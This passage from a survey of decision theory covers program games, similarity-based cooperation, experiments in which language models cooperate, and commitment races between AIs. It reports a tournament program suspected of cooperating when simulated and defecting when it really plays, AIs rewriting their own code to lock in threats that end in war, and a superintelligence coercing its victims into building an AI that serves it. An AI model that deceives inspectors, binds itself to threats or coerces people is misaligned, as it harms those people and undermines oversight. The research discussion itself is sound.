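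If two programs with different code play a Prisoner's Dilemma and each believes that their moves will match, each compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates, so the moves do match. The programs need to agree only about whether their moves will match. But the belief that their moves are unconnected is just as stable, because programs that share it both defect and nothing that happens contradicts it. Armstrong's condition therefore identifies connections that could hold between agents disposed to form them, and each agent still needs a reason to think that the other is so disposed. Later experiments instead give agents a measured degree of similarity.

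DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that a shared theory provides such a reason. Two agents who use LDT may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence and take different computational shortcuts. Their decisions may then be only weakly connected, which also undermines the hope that such agents will all make fair demands of one another.

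### What a CDT agent can do by committing itself

DiGiovanni also argues that the theorems about program games don't support LDT. A CDT agent defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if its only options are "cooperate" and "defect". But if it can choose a program to submit, and expects the other player to submit CliqueBot, it gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot. The difference is an ordinary causal effect, because the opponent's program reads the submission and reacts to it. The same is true of FairBot. Critch wrote in 2016 that CDT was not an adequate framework for describing programs that reason about each other's code, and DiGiovanni considers this potentially misleading.

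The argument succeeds for program equilibrium, because in Tennenholtz's definition players choose their programs before anyone reads them. It does not cover an agent whose opponent has already read its code. A CDT agent in that position sees nothing to gain from changing its program, so if that program defects, the agent is stuck with mutual defection.

Critics of FDT have suggested other ways to get its benefits. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and is too proud to give in to blackmail. It would cooperate with its twin because it values the twin's welfare, while still following CDT. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to characters and rules as well as to acts. Defecting can then be the right act even if a cooperative character is the right one to have, for example because others can tell what kind of person you are.

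DiGiovanni finds no clear selection pressure toward LDT, although its supporters often predict that agents who use it will get richer and displace the others. A CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor can commit itself to taking one box, and so collect the million too. Some learning methods even favor two-boxing, and he cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action from experience. Under certain assumptions, these learners can settle only on policies of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

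A commenter objected that if CDT agents do best by committing to act like LDT agents, then selection does favor LDT. DiGiovanni answered that such a commitment helps only when others can observe or predict it and respond. An agent that faces a counterfactual mugging without ever having had the chance to commit loses $100 by paying. On this view, selection favors influencing other agents' expectations, but not acting as if you had influenced them when you had no opportunity to. Whether agents can in practice learn the first habit without the second is an empirical question, since an agent that learns to keep useful commitments might easily learn the more general rule.

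### A defense of defection in concrete cases

In August 2026, the statistician Radford Neal defended CDT by describing versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could actually set up. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, relies on a long list of assumptions, of which these matter most here:

- The participants are human beings, and they include people who think carefully.
- The predictor examines each participant and fills the boxes. The participant then has ample time to think and may reach a new conclusion.
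- Participants know how accurate the predictor is. She is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, and nothing participants know about themselves should change their estimate.
- Each participant plays once and cares only about the money they receive, with no concern for other people or for future predictions.

EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. A predictor could reach that level today by using statistical patterns in facts such as age, grades and place of birth. Neal argues that taking both boxes is plainly rational in such a setting. He thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is more like a simplified, "impersonal" version of these cases, and that the right choice in it is to defect. He adds that the usual assumptions about the Dilemma exclude most people's motives.

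This argument is stronger against EDT than against LDT. A predictor who relies on place of birth is like the one who relies on nationality, and Armstrong would take both boxes from her too. Two human strangers may also be too weakly connected for an LDT agent to cooperate.

Neal holds that predicting a person near-perfectly requires simulating their thoughts. If so, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and CDT recommends taking only one box, because her choice may cause the predictor to fill it. Finney had suggested the same in 2002. The argument works only if the simulated person cares about what the real one receives.

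Between these extremes, the theories still disagree. Two copies of a program in a Prisoner's Dilemma are as alike as a person and a perfect simulation of that person, but neither copy's move causes the other's, so CDT still recommends defecting. Programs can also predict one another perfectly without simulation, as FairBot does by finding a proof. Neal sets aside artificial participants in the standard problem, so his realistic cases do not cover such programs.

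### LDT as a theory of commitment

MacAskill remarked that FDT has a different subject from CDT and EDT, because they assess acts and it seems to assess ways of deciding. In July 2026, a LessWrong contributor built on this complaint by proposing two separate theories. Decision theory would still study what it is rational to do now, while "commitment theory" would study what a person would have wanted to bind herself to in advance. Nearly everyone agrees that it is worth committing yourself to refuse blackmail or to pay the driver, if you can do so early enough. The contributor therefore recommends making one general commitment today, to act from now on as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act.

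Someone who keeps this commitment does what an FDT agent would do. She pays the driver, and in Bomb she takes Left and burns. She is honoring a decision her earlier self made, to accept a tiny risk to save $100, and she doesn't have to believe that she is changing the past or that burning is rational. A causal decision theorist could accept all of this, except perhaps that people can bind themselves so firmly, a question the contributor leaves to psychology.

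The proposal doesn't remove every disagreement. Like the CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m., a person who follows CDT has no causal reason to extend her commitment to predictors who have already examined her. The contributor thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been modeling them in enough detail. It could matter a lot for software, whose code others may have read before it first runs. The proposal also doesn't explain what a commitment would achieve against an agent that is merely similar. Two programs that have never read each other's code must still work out whether one's commitment to cooperate makes the other's more likely, which requires the account of logical dependence that FDT lacks.

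## Cooperation by simulation and by similarity, 2013 to 2026

FDT has no general method for measuring how closely two agents' decisions are connected. A program can get around this either by running its opponent's code to see what happens or by acting on an externally supplied score of how similar the two programs are. People tried simulation in amateur tournaments before anyone had a good theory of it. The similarity approach has led to theorems and, more recently, to experiments on language models.

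### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

In 2013, a member of LessWrong held a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for computer programs. Each entry was a single function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had to return "cooperate" or "defect". Entries couldn't open files, and nobody could work on more than one entry. One reader pointed out that without the limit on entries, the contest would go to whoever submitted the most copies of a program like CliqueBot.

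The easiest way to use an opponent's code was to run it. A sample program in the tournament announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* (2013), runs its opponent against CooperateBot and checks whether the opponent cooperates.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) describes a tournament with 21 entries. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponent's code and chose at random, though Sy's was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

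Random programs did well partly because simulating them did not reliably predict their moves. Such a program may cooperate when an opponent simulates it and then defect in the actual match. One entrant suspected that another program was designed to do this, sometimes cooperating in simulations but always defecting in the match itself. All but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. One of those two cooperated because the other program's code contained the word "quine", which means a program that prints its own text.

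The winning score of 39 was also partly luck. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, no program averaged more than 37.1 points. The suspected cheat came second in the reruns with an average of 36.2.

Simulation also risks an endless regress, which Howard had avoided by comparing texts. A second tournament followed in 2014, this time with repeated rounds. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), the tournament provided a built-in operation for simulating an opponent in a protected environment. This spared entrants some programming, but each still had to decide how to use the result.

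### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) stops the regress with a small probability, *e*, of cooperating outright:

```
With probability e, cooperate.
Otherwise, run the opponent against this program
and make the same move.
```

Suppose that two copies play each other and *e* is 0.1. Each copy cooperates immediately 10% of the time and otherwise runs the other. This chain of runs ends after ten steps on average, and the chance that it goes past 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies this move, and so on back to the first. Both copies therefore halt and cooperate with probability 1. They would do so even if they used different values of *e* or came from different programmers, because neither compares its program text with the other's.

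Against DefectBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise copies the defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DefectBot earns 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*, on average. If *e* is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

Deterring DefectBot isn't quite enough, because a player could also switch to a program that defects only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *p*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and the other player earns

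1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*p* − (1 − *e*)*p*².

When *e* is 1/2, a program that tosses a coin earns 3.125, slightly more than it would by cooperating. Always cooperating is the best reply only when *e* is at most 1/3, so cooperation is stable against every possible program up to 1/3, not 1/2.

In practice *e* can be much smaller. At 0.01, DefectBot earns 1.04 and a coin-tossing program like those that won in 2013 earns about 2.27, but the chain is longer, averaging 100 steps. Oesterheld's program is also not strictly unexploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time. Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot when it could safely defect. Its advantage over FairBot is that it doesn't need to search for proofs. But it relies on the opponent being unable to tell a simulation from the real match, and the suspected cheat of 2013 may have been able to do so.

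The idea is harder to apply with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts two new runs whenever it doesn't stop, and each may start two more. If *e* is below 1/2, the runs may multiply forever. This can't happen if all the programs use the same random numbers, because every run at a given depth can then stop together.

*Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) works out which outcomes programs of this kind can reach. It extends the approach to three or more players and proves a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for programs with shared randomness. Like his, the theorem allows very unequal outcomes. As Glass reports, the paper shows that without shared randomness, simulating programs can't reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

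### Seeing only a similarity score

Companies rarely publish their programs, and a program may be too large for another to analyze. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, therefore asked how much players could achieve if each program received only one number measuring how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the programs might learn that they came from the same code base.

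In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Each player submits a threshold policy, which cooperates if the reported difference is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference never exceeds them, so both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose that one player tries to gain by lowering their threshold to 0.9:

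1. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so both policies see a difference of 0.1 plus the error.
2. The first policy cooperates when the error is at most 0.8, which is 80% of the time.
3. The second cooperates when the error is at most 0.9, which is 90% of the time.
4. The first player gets 3 × 0.9 for the other's cooperation and 0.2 for their own defections, a total of 2.9.

If a player's policy defects more often, it becomes less like the other policy, which then defects more often too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose a threshold of 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose 0.25, in which case both policies cooperate only a quarter of the time, or for each to choose any threshold of 0 or less, in which case they never cooperate. As with CliqueBot, the score makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee that the players reach it.

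The main theorem is another folk theorem. An outcome can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if it gives each player at least their threat point. In this sense, players who see only one number can achieve as much as players who see each other's complete source code. However, the proof uses an artificial measure, which is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise. This measure can even support an outcome where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, although such policies are hardly similar.

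A second theorem excludes such outcomes by restricting the measure and the game. The measure must treat the players alike and never rate another policy as closer to a given policy than an exact copy, and its high values must reveal little. The game must be symmetric, and each player's action must contribute a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players gives them equal payoffs, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

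This is a rare case where equal division follows from the players' incentives rather than from a prior belief about what is fair. The result depends heavily on the symmetry of the game. Copying a buyer's policy doesn't help a seller, and most bargaining is between people in different positions.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They made the game harder by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with two complicated functions that the networks had to approximate. Mutual cooperation gave each network a score of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. They trained the two networks in turn, each to improve its own score against the other.

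In 26 runs that started from random networks, the players generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains nothing by responding to similarity if its opponent doesn't. In another 28 runs, each network first practiced against copies of itself and against random networks, and learned to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs usually differed by less than 0.1. The networks cooperated almost fully after practicing, but much less once they began adjusting to each other.

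None of this needs LDT, because choosing a policy causally affects the other policy's behavior through the score, just as submitting a program does in a program game. The case is harder when an agent has already read the score and must decide what to do. A causal decision theorist would say the other player's move is now independent of the agent's, however high the score. Several recent experiments put language models in roughly this position.

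### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They had models predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by name. Programs that act at random were harder to predict, as the 2013 entrants had found.

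They then had a model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages, each with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Between stages, the model received the opponent's last program and the results so far, and could rewrite its own program. The programs could also inspect their opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive where it helped.

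The programs inspected their opponents' code much more in the first stage than afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler over time, settling on variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. These strategies sustain cooperation through retaliation, which requires neither source code nor similarity between the players. In a simulation of which types would spread through a population, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect colored coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers displaced both.

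In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that compare features of an opponent's text with their own and cooperate if the two are similar. Two separately written programs played each other in each of ten 20-round matches. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round.

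This looks like a more tolerant CliqueBot, but the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on something like Tit for Tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that followed only that suggestion would also keep cooperating. The figures don't separate the two explanations, and a single-round version of the test would have been more informative.

### Language models that are told how alike they are

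In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, which ruled out retaliation. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. They told the models to maximize their own points and gave them a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the other player reasons about the same strategic problem. The other player saw the same information. An earlier prompt had described the two players only as "similar", which the models interpreted in at least three different ways.

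When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each score:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
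| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, rising to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | A mixture at every score, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Many of their written explanations include a calculation that treats the score, *s*, as the probability that the other player reaches the same conclusion. The score doesn't determine what the other player does otherwise. The models usually assumed that it defects, which makes cooperating worth 2*s* and defecting worth 1, so cooperation is better above 50%. A few answers assumed that it does the opposite of what the model does, which makes defecting worth 3 − 2*s* and raises the threshold to 75%.

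The models' responses to changed payoffs are better evidence than their explanations. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5, and a lone defector's to 6, the calculated threshold fell to 20%. With payoffs of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%. A general tendency to cooperate with similar players would not explain why the models' thresholds moved close to the calculated ones.

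The explanations fit this too. A separate model sorted them into 17 types and found self-interest in nearly all of them and concern for the group's total payoff in very few. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. GPT-5.4 mini, however, argued like a causal decision theorist. Even at 100%, it gave the same reply that a game theorist can make to Hofstadter, that defection dominates and the other player would notice this too.

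So several of these models reason from similarity, as an EDT agent would, but they are much worse at recognizing when the similarity score is meaningless. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated such scores as worthless, yet at 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt said "X% different" instead of "X% similar", Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude never cooperated.

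The models' own judgments of similarity were not much better. Kundu and colleagues first measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to a very hard academic exam. The scores were low, and the models defected when they saw them, for an average payoff of 1.02, barely above mutual defection. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and rated the similarity itself, the ratings were high and the average payoff rose to 1.62, even though the models were no more alike. An agent that cooperates because of an inflated rating is easy to exploit, since a defector only has to write explanations that sound familiar.

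Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that agents can also cooperate without being given a score. Their agents, built on large general-purpose models, planned ahead in simple social dilemmas and consistently settled on stable cooperation. They propose that such an agent is uncertain about its own decision procedure, so it predicts its own actions along with everyone else's. If it infers that its partner behaves as it does, its own decision to cooperate becomes evidence that the partner will cooperate. They replace the Nash equilibrium with an "embedded equilibrium" that takes this evidence into account.

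Kundu and colleagues note that the agents in this work infer similarity from a history of interaction. This is more realistic than stating similarity as a percentage in a prompt, but the agents also learn from that history whether a partner has cooperated. Separating the effect of similarity from that of past cooperation would need a partner that has cooperated but reasons differently, or one that reasons similarly but has had no chance to show it.

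### Strategies written in plain English

Glass replaced programs with strategies written as short English documents. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units of a resource and either splits them equally with a recipient or takes everything. The dictator can first read the recipient's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judges each round by reading both documents and deciding what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against itself. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so two players who share with each other each get a total payoff of 6.87 over the two rounds, while two who take everything each get 4.11.

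Mirror scored highest of the nine strategies, with 59.06 points. It shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. "Always share" came eighth with 48.08, and "always take" came last with 40.43. One other model matched the judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and another matched it on 78.

When Mirror meets its own copy, both sharing and both taking are consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem settles this question for FairBot, and a random chance of stopping settles it for Oesterheld's program. Here the judge decides that they share. In one case that depended on this question, its stated reason was that reciprocal strategies are cooperative by nature. Glass thinks this is probably what the writer intended, but admits that logic doesn't require it. With a less charitable judge, two Mirrors might not cooperate.

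Glass argues that the game rewards functional decision theory, because taking always benefits the dictator in the current round, yet strategies that always take do badly. But as in other program games, a writer who follows CDT would also have reason to submit something like Mirror. The experiment also gives little evidence about how language models play such games. The model was never a player with something to gain, and most of the strategies don't depend on how similar the recipient is.

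Its most interesting result is that two strategies that cooperate with ordinary reciprocators and punish defectors also punish each other. Cooperation Coalition, which came second, takes from defectors and from any strategy that shares with defectors. Chivalry, which came third, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat a strategy that always shares. The Coalition would take from such a strategy, so Chivalry takes from the Coalition, and the Coalition takes from Chivalry as well. Because they differ over how to treat a third party that is absent from their meetings, each gets 4.11 from those meetings instead of 6.87.

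### Agents who never meet

The players in all these experiments have some information about each other, whether a text, a score or a history. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes cooperation without any of these. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different goals. They are too far away to send us messages or be affected by anything we do. But if we decide to promote their goals as well as our own, that is evidence that they are also promoting other agents' goals, and that some of them are promoting ours. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

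A CDT agent has no reason to take part, since its help causes nothing in return. An EDT agent may take part if there are enough distant agents and their choices correlate strongly enough with its own. An LDT agent's decision depends on whether the distant agents' choices come from the same decision procedure as its own, as with Leslie's double in the other half of the universe.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't determine how much each agent should give. Suppose civilizations A and B each have 10 units of resources, and each unit a civilization spends on its own goal achieves 1 unit of value. Because of local conditions, a unit that A spends on B's goal achieves 3 for B, and a unit that B spends on A's goal achieves 2 for A. Each roughly knows the other's situation, but they can't communicate.

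| Resources given | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gives anything | 10 | 10 |
| A gives 10, B gives 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A gives 7.5, B gives 10 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| A gives 5, B gives 10 | 25 | 15 |

The last three outcomes are all on the Pareto frontier, and both civilizations prefer each of them to giving nothing. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the gains, which selects the second row. Equalizing the gains selects the third row, but only if a unit of value to A is comparable with a unit of value to B.

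A and B are in different positions, so even if they decide alike, they needn't make the same gift. They can still share a rule for how much each should give. If A instead reasons only about its own case and keeps back a few units, this is evidence mainly about other agents in A's position, who also benefit from keeping units back.

Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. He shows that the participants must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. With equal weights, both civilizations in the example give everything. A holds anything back only if its own value counts at least three times as much as B's. Choosing the weights is therefore the same problem as choosing the division.

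Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale. He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a Schelling point, but finds that it is sometimes unstable because the members of a subgroup may do better by cooperating only with each other.

Yudkowsky's bargainers could protect themselves against a skewed idea of fairness by accepting less than they considered fair only when the other side lost too. Agents in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) never see each other's offers, so they can't protect themselves this way. One agent's rule for dividing the gains helps that agent only if the other independently arrives at a compatible rule.

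## Threats and races to commit, 2019 to 2026

Unlike agents that never meet, agents that can learn about each other may each gain by fixing a demand before finding out what the other wants. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Forum members had discussed versions of it since 2009, but he was the first to state it in general terms.

### The first to commit wins

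The standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can keep going ("dare") or swerve. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column dares | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Column throws their steering wheel out of the window while Row is watching. Row now gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring, so Row swerves and Column gets 5. Each driver therefore wants to be the first to throw out the wheel. If both do it before noticing that the other has, they crash.

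Whether a driver should throw out the wheel depends on the probability, *p*, that the other driver is already bound. The expected payoff is 5 − 14*p* for throwing it out and 3 − 2*p* for keeping it, assuming that two drivers who keep their wheels will both swerve. So a driver gains by throwing out the wheel whenever *p* is below 1/6.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than philosophers usually do. These agents choose entirely by expected future consequences and ignore how the situation came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect.

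Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on how much it has learned or worked out about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that studies its opponent may discover that the opponent is already committed, and a consequentialist will then give in, as the superintelligence does when it predicts that a human will write $9 and so settles for $1. A consequentialist therefore has a reason to commit early in its own reasoning, when it knows least. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents also have an incentive to do that too soon.

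In his example of how this could go wrong, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. They meet many years later and go to war.

Suppose they have 10 units of a resource to divide, and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the resource in proportion to the most each could get, which is 10 for A and 5 for B, so A gets 6⅔ and B gets 3⅓. If A believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B in the Nash solution, their claims add up to 11⅔. Each sees the other's honest claim as attempted bullying and has bound itself to retaliate.

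Kokotajlo argued that AIs might ruin themselves to carry out a threat, even though people seldom do. In his view, an AI could bind itself permanently by editing its own code, and might find it easier than a person to convince others that it had done so. It might also have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He wasn't certain that the problem would be serious, but thought the stakes justified much more work on it.

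### Yudkowsky, Dai and Kokotajlo

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who appears committed. If someone demands $6 of the $10 in the Ultimatum Game, he agrees with a probability just under 5/6, following the rejection rule he had devised years before. The other side then expects slightly less than the $5 it would have got by demanding a fair split. Committing earlier doesn't help, because his answer depends only on the size of the demand.

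He also distrusted any argument concluding that the agent with less computing power gets $9. He had once distrusted the claim that two superintelligences must defect against each other in the same way, and that distrust had led him to timeless decision theory.

Kokotajlo largely agreed. He had limited his claim to consequentialists, and Yudkowsky's Responder isn't one, because it sometimes gives up $4 and gets nothing in return. But Kokotajlo wasn't confident that the AIs people build would reason like the Responder, because experts who are asked what rationality is will offer CDT, EDT or Nash equilibrium. An AI might learn one of these early and be caught in a commitment race before it had learned anything better.

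Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even one as informal as his original description of UDT1.1. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and everyone else who tried seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. It seemed just as plausible to him that the best agents can do is try to win the races by making clever commitments quickly, with some trade and cooperation mixed in.

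Yudkowsky then conceded that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural issue. He had been describing properties a solution should have, but had no way to derive one from first principles. So all three accepted that the rule for dividing $10 is not yet a general theory. They disagreed mainly about how much we can infer from the rule's existence about what very capable agents will do.

Kokotajlo thought there might be no simple algorithm that handles these situations well, but he was fairly hopeful. An agent could adopt norms that human societies have developed for getting along. It could avoid thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had settled on a good way to bargain. It could also follow a near-absolute rule against letting others exploit it. Threats benefit the agents who make them only when victims give in, so bullying becomes less rewarding as more agents adopt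 such defenses. He pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

Dai was less hopeful about AIs that learn from people or defer to them, because people handle threats badly. Many give in to bluffs, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. He also thought that exploitation could become much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, and can't make them too unhappy without risking a revolt. A superintelligence could instead demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over.

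### When the other side doesn't respond to you

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni examines the general form of Yudkowsky's reply. He calls it the Fair Policy. An agent that follows it binds itself to ask for a fair share, and the more unfair a demand is, the more likely the agent is to refuse it. Even if everyone who makes a fair demand has the same division in mind, he argues, the policy prevents conflict only if one of these is true:

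- Nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it.
- The other side chooses its policy as a response to yours.

He doubts that all agents will adopt it. An agent may have to commit long before its reasoning is close to perfect. The best way to bargain also depends on the other party, so agents with different histories or initial beliefs may learn different methods.

He also sees no reason to be confident that others will respond. An agent that follows the Fair Policy refuses to adapt to the other side's demand, because it doesn't want to be exploited. The other side can reason the same way and commit to a large demand without considering how anyone will react.

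Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and each has bound itself to demand $6. The demands add up to $12, so both get nothing. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes how AIs could end up in this kind of conflict. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. An AI could add a clause that cancels its demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But it may leave the clause out because the other side might see it and exploit it by demanding more.

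If one of the two agents follows Yudkowsky's rule instead, it gives in about five times out of six. On average it gets about $3.33, and the committed agent gets just under $5. Both do better than before, but the agent following the rule would have got $4 by always giving in.

The rule is therefore worth following only if enough of the other agents set their demands by predicting the reply. Let *f* be the fraction who do. These agents demand $5 from an agent that follows the rule and $6 from one that always gives in, while everyone else demands $6 regardless. Following the rule then earns about 5*f* + 3.33(1 − *f*) dollars on average, which is more than the $4 from always giving in if *f* is above 40%. If the agents who predict the reply would demand $9 from one that always gives in, *f* needs to be only about 14%. Yudkowsky's case is strong if most bargainers respond to incentives, but DiGiovanni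 objects that nobody knows whether they will.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal. They are risky, and a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand because it treats the two sides alike. He objects only to being certain that very capable agents will always avoid disaster.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that an opponent could turn Yudkowsky's method against him. The opponent would check which division Yudkowsky considers fair and punish him in proportion to how far that is from the division it considers fair, trying to shape his incentives exactly as he tries to shape everyone else's. Yudkowsky answered that he would still refuse, and that it was such opponents' bad luck that they would find no way to change his behavior. The commenter replied that it was also bad luck for Yudkowsky, because he would lose money too.

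Updateless agents can still end up in conflict, even though they don't need to commit themselves in advance. DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness could prevent careless commitments, and an "open-minded" version could even allow for options that the agent hadn't thought of. But when two updateless agents meet, each disregards what it learns about the other's demand, because taking it into account would weaken its bargaining position. They are in effect choosing at the same time, as in ordinary Chicken. With the payoffs above, suppose that each starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the other will dare. Daring then has an expected payoff of 3.6 and swerving 2.8, so both dare and both get −9.

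Another commenter suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold in case the other throws out the steering wheel, because a commitment can't influence a driver who doesn't see it. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is also a kind of commitment, since the blindfolded driver has decided to act on prior beliefs whatever the other does. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, but they can still crash.

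### Threats and offers

An offer adds an option that the other side can decline without being worse off than if the two had never met. A threat makes refusing worse than never having met, and carrying it out usually hurts the person who made it too. In 1984, Derek Parfit drew a related distinction between threats and warnings. If I say I will do something unless you do as I ask, my statement is a warning if the action would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us.

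A baker who refuses to give away bread isn't making a threat, because giving it away would cost her money. The case is less clear if she would profit from selling at $5 but refuses to take less than $9, because she is giving up a profitable sale to put pressure on the buyer. Parfit's examples of threats include a person who refuses to cooperate unless they get the largest share. Whether the buyer should resist the baker as they would a blackmailer depends on what price is fair, so a rule against giving in to threats can't replace a standard for what is fair. The ROSE value, published in 2022, is meant to make the division itself resistant to threats.

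Parfit also described a case in which ignoring threats first helps and then fails. You and I share a desert island and can see each other's intentions perfectly. You have a bomb that could destroy the island, and you make yourself into someone who always carries out threats, so you can force me to work for you. I then make myself into someone who always ignores threats. Threatening me is now pointless, and my slavery ends. But one day you forget that I have changed, and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and you set off the bomb.

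Parfit concludes that it was rational for me to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one. Gauthier would disagree, as would defenders of FDT, who see the refusal as part of the policy that ended the slavery. Both sides can agree that the policy removes the reason to threaten me for anyone who considers how I will react, but that it does nothing about a threat from someone who hasn't considered my reaction and is bound to carry the threat out.

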